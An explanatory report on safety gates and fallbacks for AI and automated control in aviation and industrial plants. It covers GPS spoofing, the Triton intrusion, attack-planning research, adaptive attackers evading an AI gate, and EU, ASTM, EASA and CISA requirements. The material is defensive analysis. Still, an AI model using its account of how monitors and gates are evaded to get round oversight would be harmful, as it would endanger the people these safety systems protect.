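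The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* reports pilots' accounts from routes near the Middle East, the Baltic and the Black Sea. A French pilots' union told Dawn about an aircraft leaving Beirut whose instruments placed it at the level of the Alps. The Aviation Herald's *"PULL UP, PULL UP!" yet again* records a false warning on a Boeing 737 near Tel Aviv in July 2025, after both GPS receivers had failed. These reports show how the failure unfolds but cannot establish how often it occurs.

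### Ignoring or silencing the warning

In cruise, a crew can safely dismiss a terrain warning if the barometric altimeter shows that they are above every mountain on Earth. In its crew guidance, the GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) also suggests switching off the look-ahead function at cruising height if the airline has an approved procedure for it. This prevents false warnings when real ones are practically impossible.

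If the function stays off during the descent, the crew loses its protection and has only the older warnings, which cover the ground directly below. Switching it back on may not help, because the terrain warning system does not work correctly after spoofing even when GPS has returned, according to the workgroup's summary. An airline manager told Dawn that false alerts can occur hours later, as a flight nears its destination. Alerts there may also be caused by real mountains.

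Weighing the harm of a needless climb against the harm a justified one prevents can require crews to obey warnings that are almost always false. In a made-up example, a needless climb does 1 unit of harm and a justified one prevents 10,000. The crew should then climb whenever the chance of real terrain exceeds about 0.01%. If one warning in 1,000 is real, they should obey every warning, including the 999 false ones. Few people would keep doing that, because alarm fatigue reduces attention, and the workgroup's summary already describes an "increasing normalization of risk".

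Now suppose the climb takes the aircraft through busy airspace, so a needless climb counts as a loss of 20 units. The threshold rises to 0.2%, and the same warning no longer justifies a climb. Someone who transmits false signals can therefore do harm in two ways. The crew may obey a false warning and climb into the path of other traffic, or they may learn to distrust warnings and ignore a real one. The crew benefits from evidence that does not depend on the false signal, such as the radio altimeter, a ground-based navigation beacon or a controller's radar.

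### The intrusion that shut down a petrochemical plant

In 2017, intruders broke into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Investigators named their malicious software Triton. Safety controllers are separate from the equipment that runs a plant. They monitor quantities such as pressure and temperature, and act as a gate whose only action is to shut the process down when one of these passes its limit.

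A US Department of Justice indictment made public in March 2022 charged an employee of a Russian defence research institute. The indictment alleges that the intruders designed Triton to stop the safety controllers from working while everything appeared normal. But Triton caused a fault, and the controllers carried out two emergency shutdowns.

FireEye, the security company that responded to the incident, reported in December 2017 that the controllers shut the plant down after redundant processors inside a controller failed a check that their programs matched. The shutdown was therefore a response to this mismatch rather than to a dangerous pressure or temperature. FireEye judged with moderate confidence that the intruders had not meant to stop the plant.

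The plant shut down twice before anyone discovered the intrusion. Julian Gutmanis, one of the responders, later said publicly that engineers had blamed the first shutdown, in June, on a mechanical fault. The plant restarted, then shut down again in August. A shutdown protects people while it lasts, but it reveals an attack only if someone finds out why it happened.

Disabling the protection would have caused an accident only if something else had also gone wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a process becomes dangerous once in ten years and that its safety controllers fail once in 1,000 such occasions. An accident then happens about once in 10,000 years. With the controllers secretly disabled, it happens about once in ten years. If the attacker can also push the process past its limits, it happens when the attacker chooses. The Justice Department said that the intruders could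 have damaged the plant and injured people nearby. Their actual plans have not been publicly established.

Triton is evidence from real operation, but it is a single case, and investigators know about it because the attackers made a mistake. If their software had passed the internal check, it would not have caused the shutdown that revealed the attack. The case therefore cannot show how often failing safe exposes an intruder.

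### When the response to a fault creates a new exposure

After a shutdown or a fault, staff follow a procedure in which they read the alarms, inspect equipment and may connect computers that are normally kept apart. Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Graph*, studied whether these steps can help an attacker. Earlier models traced how a cyberattack could cause a physical fault but did not cover the response to it.

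Their model describes a plant by the set *s* of statements that are currently true, such as "the pressure sensor has failed". Every attack step, fault and safety measure is an action *a* with a list of conditions, pre(*a*). The action is possible only if all its conditions are in *s*. It then removes some statements, del(*a*), and adds others, add(*a*), so that the new state is

(*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

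A planning program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the attacker's starting point to the worst outcome. The sequence can include an ordinary maintenance step, because that step may create a condition that a later attack step needs.

Podder and colleagues applied the model to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have long used as a benchmark. They modelled 32 faults, each with five or six safety measures taken from safety manuals. The worst outcome was a reactor rupture. When the model contained only attacks and faults, the planner found a way to cause an initial pressure fault but no way to cause a rupture. After the researchers added the prescribed responses, the planner found a way to cause one, because responding to the fault required staff to connect a diagnostic computer to the network, where the attacker could reach it.

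The procedure looked successful to the operators because the model still recorded a normal recovery at that stage. Keeping the diagnostic computer isolated during the check closed the route. Skipping the check also closed it, but a real fault in the control program might then go unnoticed, so isolation is the better remedy.

The researchers replayed the planner's sequence on a test bench with virtual machines and a simulated process. This showed that such a route can exist, but not how likely an attacker is to find it or how many real plants have one. Each safety measure in the model has a fixed yes-or-no outcome, so the model leaves out probabilities and operators' hesitation. The attacker also uses only known weaknesses. The planner misses any connection that the engineers left out of their plant description.

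Based on the study, engineers testing a gate on AI recommendations would need to list what changes after it acts, including which computers come online, which protections staff suspend and which data the fallback begins to use. Tests of alarms and overrides do not include this check. An attacker who cannot defeat the gate may still be able to trigger it and exploit those changes. False terrain warnings work the same way, because the climb they cause is a correct response to a false alarm.

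### When stopping is a safe fallback

A rover standing still in a corridor needs no further control, so stopping is close to an ideal fallback for it. In a chemical plant, cutting off the feed removes the source of new heat and pressure, but the material already in the reactor may still need cooling. Shutdown is safe there if the cooling and pressure relief keep working without the systems that have failed or that an attacker has compromised.

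Stopping a function that people depend on causes harm of its own. Cutting power to a district may protect a transformer but endanger patients on home ventilators, and an insulin pump can pause only for a while. This harm grows with time, so a gate needs a limit on how long the stop may last and a plan for what replaces it.

An aircraft cannot stop in flight. The F-16's fallback is a manoeuvre that lasts seconds, after which someone has to fly the jet again. It worked in the two Nevada cases partly because both pilots regained consciousness.

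This difference also determines what a gate should do when its data may be unreliable. Skoog's first rule is to manoeuvre the jet only with reasonable certainty that this won't make matters worse, so the F-16 system should leave the pilot in control when its inputs may be wrong. The safety controllers at the petrochemical plant did the opposite and stopped the process. Each choice suits its machine, but if a gate doesn't intervene when its data is suspect, an attacker who corrupts that data could remove the protection without any visible event. If the gate stops the process instead, the same attack halts production every time, but the operator notices.

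Frequent, expensive shutdowns can weaken that advantage, because they give staff a strong reason to accept the first harmless explanation and restart, as they did in June 2017. But a plant can stay shut until someone finds the cause, while an airliner with an unreliable terrain warning still has to land.

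## What laws, standards and official guidance require

The engineers who built the gates described so far chose their own thresholds and tests. Official documents limit those choices less than one might expect. Security agencies have published guidance on AI in industrial plants, the EU's AI Act has two relevant articles, ASTM has a standard for aircraft, and the EU aviation regulator EASA is drafting rules for machine learning. Of these, only the AI Act is law, and its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

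### Joint guidance for industrial plants

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises owners and operators of critical infrastructure on how to integrate AI securely into operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA, a US cyber security agency, wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies.

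The agencies ask operators to list every AI component, log its inputs and outputs, and define thresholds for safe behaviour. The logs should distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can trace a bad command. Operators should also know how many false positives to expect and compare that number with the base rate of real events. If real events are rare, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can still produce alarms that are nearly all false.

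The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. If the AI changes the control logic, a safety threshold or an alternative sensor should prompt a person to intervene. Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or what they can see and hear. This helps against false data unless the attacker has falsified the other evidence too. The agencies also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants.

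For fail-safe operation, operators should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Their safety and incident plans should include steps for bypassing the AI. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI lasting access back in, since an intruder could use that access.

All of this is voluntary, and the guidance contains no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate. It includes a fictional assessment of an AI that predicts generator failures, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The assessment's only target for false alarms is that they be "rare". The agencies recommend regular red teaming, in which friendly testers attack the system, but do not say how much the testers should know about its defences.

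### Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act binds providers, the companies that develop or sell AI systems in the EU, and deployers, the organisations that use them. Articles 14 and 15 cover only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices (Annex I). The second is AI for the uses listed in Annex III, which in the version adopted in 2024 include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

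The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed them. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Article 14 has the same dates.

The amended text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state. Deployers must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

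These duties ensure that a person can override the AI, but that person may not know when an override is needed. A grid dispatcher who sees the same false reading that the AI received could press the stop button but would see no need to. Article 14 does not require an automatic gate, and a gate that left no role for a person would not satisfy it.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15* lists attacks that providers must guard against where appropriate, including manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model err. A false sensor reading doesn't quite fit that description, because a model given a false water level may respond to it correctly. But the article also imposes a broader duty to resist outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its outputs, and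 this probably covers false readings.

Neither article sets a detection rate or a false-alarm limit. In the instructions for use, providers must state their system's accuracy and how they measured it. Article 9 requires them to test the system against metrics and probability thresholds defined beforehand, but the Act does not set the values. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

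Neither article prescribes testing with adaptive attackers. However, Article 8, reproduced in *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, ties compliance to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If experts come to regard such testing as normal practice, providers may find it hard to justify leaving it out.

### ASTM's standard for aircraft

ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), turns the idea behind Simplex into requirements for designers. It applies to aircraft with a "complex function", such as a neural network, that was not developed to the usual aviation standards. The designer surrounds this function with four simpler components.

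An input manager checks the incoming data. It might reject a compass heading above 360 degrees, or check whether separately measured quantities are physically consistent. A safety monitor then compares the aircraft's behaviour with a trigger threshold, which lies inside the limits the aircraft must never exceed. If the behaviour crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function and a switch gives that function control. The recovery function keeps the aircraft within the limits and, if possible, returns it to a state where the complex function can resume.

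ASTM calls a component assured if there is enough evidence that it meets an acceptable level of rigour. All four components must be assured, to a level that depends on a safety assessment of the aircraft, and the recovery function may use only assured data. The complex function needs no such evidence. The designer must also account for every delay between the first sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

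The protection works only where both a monitor and a recovery function work. Let *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on be the sets of conditions in which each monitor can detect misbehaviour, and *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on the sets in which each recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The conditions covered are

(*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …).

Suppose a drone's only monitor works up to a height of 120 metres and its only recovery manoeuvre needs a height of at least 15 metres. Together they cover heights from 15 to 120 metres, and ASTM requires the designer to ensure that the system is used only in that range. But if a false signal gives the drone's height as 30 metres when it is really 10, the drone will appear to be within the range even though the manoeuvre would fail.

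ASTM's requirements do not mention attackers. The input manager might catch crudely falsified data, but false positions that change as a real aircraft's would could pass its checks and then count as assured data. ASTM sets no minimum detection rate. It recommends an "acceptable" false-alarm rate and leaves the figure to the specification of the larger system, such as the whole aircraft.

The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes it compulsory. ASTM wrote it for unmanned aircraft, though it may also suit crewed ones. Manufacturers can probably upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, but they would still be wise to retest the monitor after each upgrade.

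### EASA's unfinished rules for machine learning

The AI Act affects aircraft through EU aviation law, so EASA is working out what the Act's requirements mean for aviation. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and released a draft of its third guidance paper in June 2026. The draft extends earlier guidance to systems that may operate with no person present. Both documents are proposals and are not yet binding.

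In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) describes an approach in which an applicant declares the system's operational domain, the conditions in which it will work, and provides evidence that it performs safely there. Authorities might ask whether this evidence covers abnormal and borderline conditions as well as normal ones. They might also ask how the operator will detect worsening performance, changes in the data, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour once the system is in service. EASA warns that placing a person in the loop is not enough, and asks whether the person's role is realistic when something goes wrong.

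Declaring a domain is easier than building a useful monitor from it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes EASA's guidance as limited on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into requirements for its neural network. The runway detector's approach region was precisely defined, yet the monitor built from that region was barely better than chance at identifying the network's errors.

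Under EASA's principle of proportionality, an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its outputs. This could make gates attractive. The ordinary gate in the solar-power study would not meet this condition, because it shared the AI's telemetry.

EASA's summary gives no detection rate, false-alarm limit or compulsory test with adaptive attackers. The amount of evidence it calls for depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. Guidance like this can become binding later. For example, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's proposed *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* draws on an earlier EASA paper. A special condition is a requirement for novel technology in a particular product.

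### Pump settings at a water plant

Suppose an AI at a water plant in the EU recommends pump speeds that save electricity while keeping a storage tank from overflowing or running dry. A gate checks each recommendation against the tank's level and can hand control to a conventional level controller.

The joint guidance applies to the utility but is not binding. If the utility follows it, an operator approves changes to pump speed, the plant logs every recommendation, and staff can check the level with a separate float switch. The utility also practises running the plant without the AI and decides in advance when the conventional controller takes over.

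The AI Act's duties depend on whether the AI is a safety component. Under the 2024 definition, it can be one if its failure would endanger people or property. An AI that could overflow the tank or leave a hospital without water might qualify. If an independent gate reliably prevents both, the provider could argue that the AI only saves electricity. A gate that uses AI might then be the high-risk system, since the Act's explanatory text lists monitoring water pressure as an example of a safety component. The same text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so a learned attack detector may not be high-risk, even if the gate depends on it.

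From December 2027, if the AI that recommends pump settings is high-risk, its provider must let operators reject a setting and stop the AI safely. Disconnecting the AI and leaving the conventional controller running would be better than halting the pumps, which could cut off the town's water supply.

Engineers at a water plant could borrow from ASTM's standard and EASA's material, although neither applies to water plants. ASTM's design would require evidence for the level check, the switch and the conventional controller. Under EASA's approach, the provider would state the range of flows and tank levels for which it has tested the AI.

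| Source | Binding? | Addressed to | Detection or false-alarm limit | Test with adaptive attackers | Water plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners | No | Infrastructure owners and operators | None | Red teaming recommended, attacker's knowledge not specified | Applies as advice |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly providers | None | Not specified | Applies if the AI is a safety component |
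| ASTM F3269 | Only if a regulator or contract requires it | Aircraft designers | Designer specifies an acceptable false-alarm rate | Not specified | Does not apply |
| EASA | Not yet | Aviation companies and authorities | None in its 2026 summary | Not specified in its 2026 summary | Does not apply |

### Who should set the numbers

A single limit would affect sectors very differently. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per check, a car that makes ten checks a second would get a false alarm every ten seconds on average, while a plant that checks every five minutes would get about three a day. The harm from a needless override also varies, since it may be negligible when a pump is slowed for an hour but can be fatal when a car brakes hard on a motorway.

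Regulators in each sector know these consequences, and some already set numerical targets. For large airliners, for instance, they expect catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Such a target suits parts that fail at random, but nobody can estimate the frequency of a new kind of attack nearly that precisely. A fixed detection rate would also not show how well a detector catches stealthy attacks.

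The argument for common minimum tests is that without them, suppliers can choose attacks their products handle well. Xia's gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests in the main test but far more when the attackers knew its design. A supplier who stopped after the first test could truthfully advertise 3.1%, and a small water utility could not easily find out about the higher rate.

Every sector could use the same tests, with each regulator setting its own pass marks. Suppliers could report false alarms per day in normal operation, the delay before an alarm, and the harm done by an attacker who knows how the gate works and has a stated amount of access. The Commission could use Article 15 to encourage such measurements, and the agencies behind the joint guidance could recommend them without waiting for legislation.

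A minimum test would also need a minimum size. A gate that wrongly approves 1% of unsafe requests still has a 5% chance of making no errors in 300 independent trials, so a clean result in 50 trials proves little. A detector that averages one false alarm a month has a 5% chance of raising none in three months. Utilities could easily collect three months of ordinary data. Attacks are harder to sample, since testing 300 variations of one known attack reveals little about how the system would handle a new one, and a common test would need regular updates as attackers find new methods.
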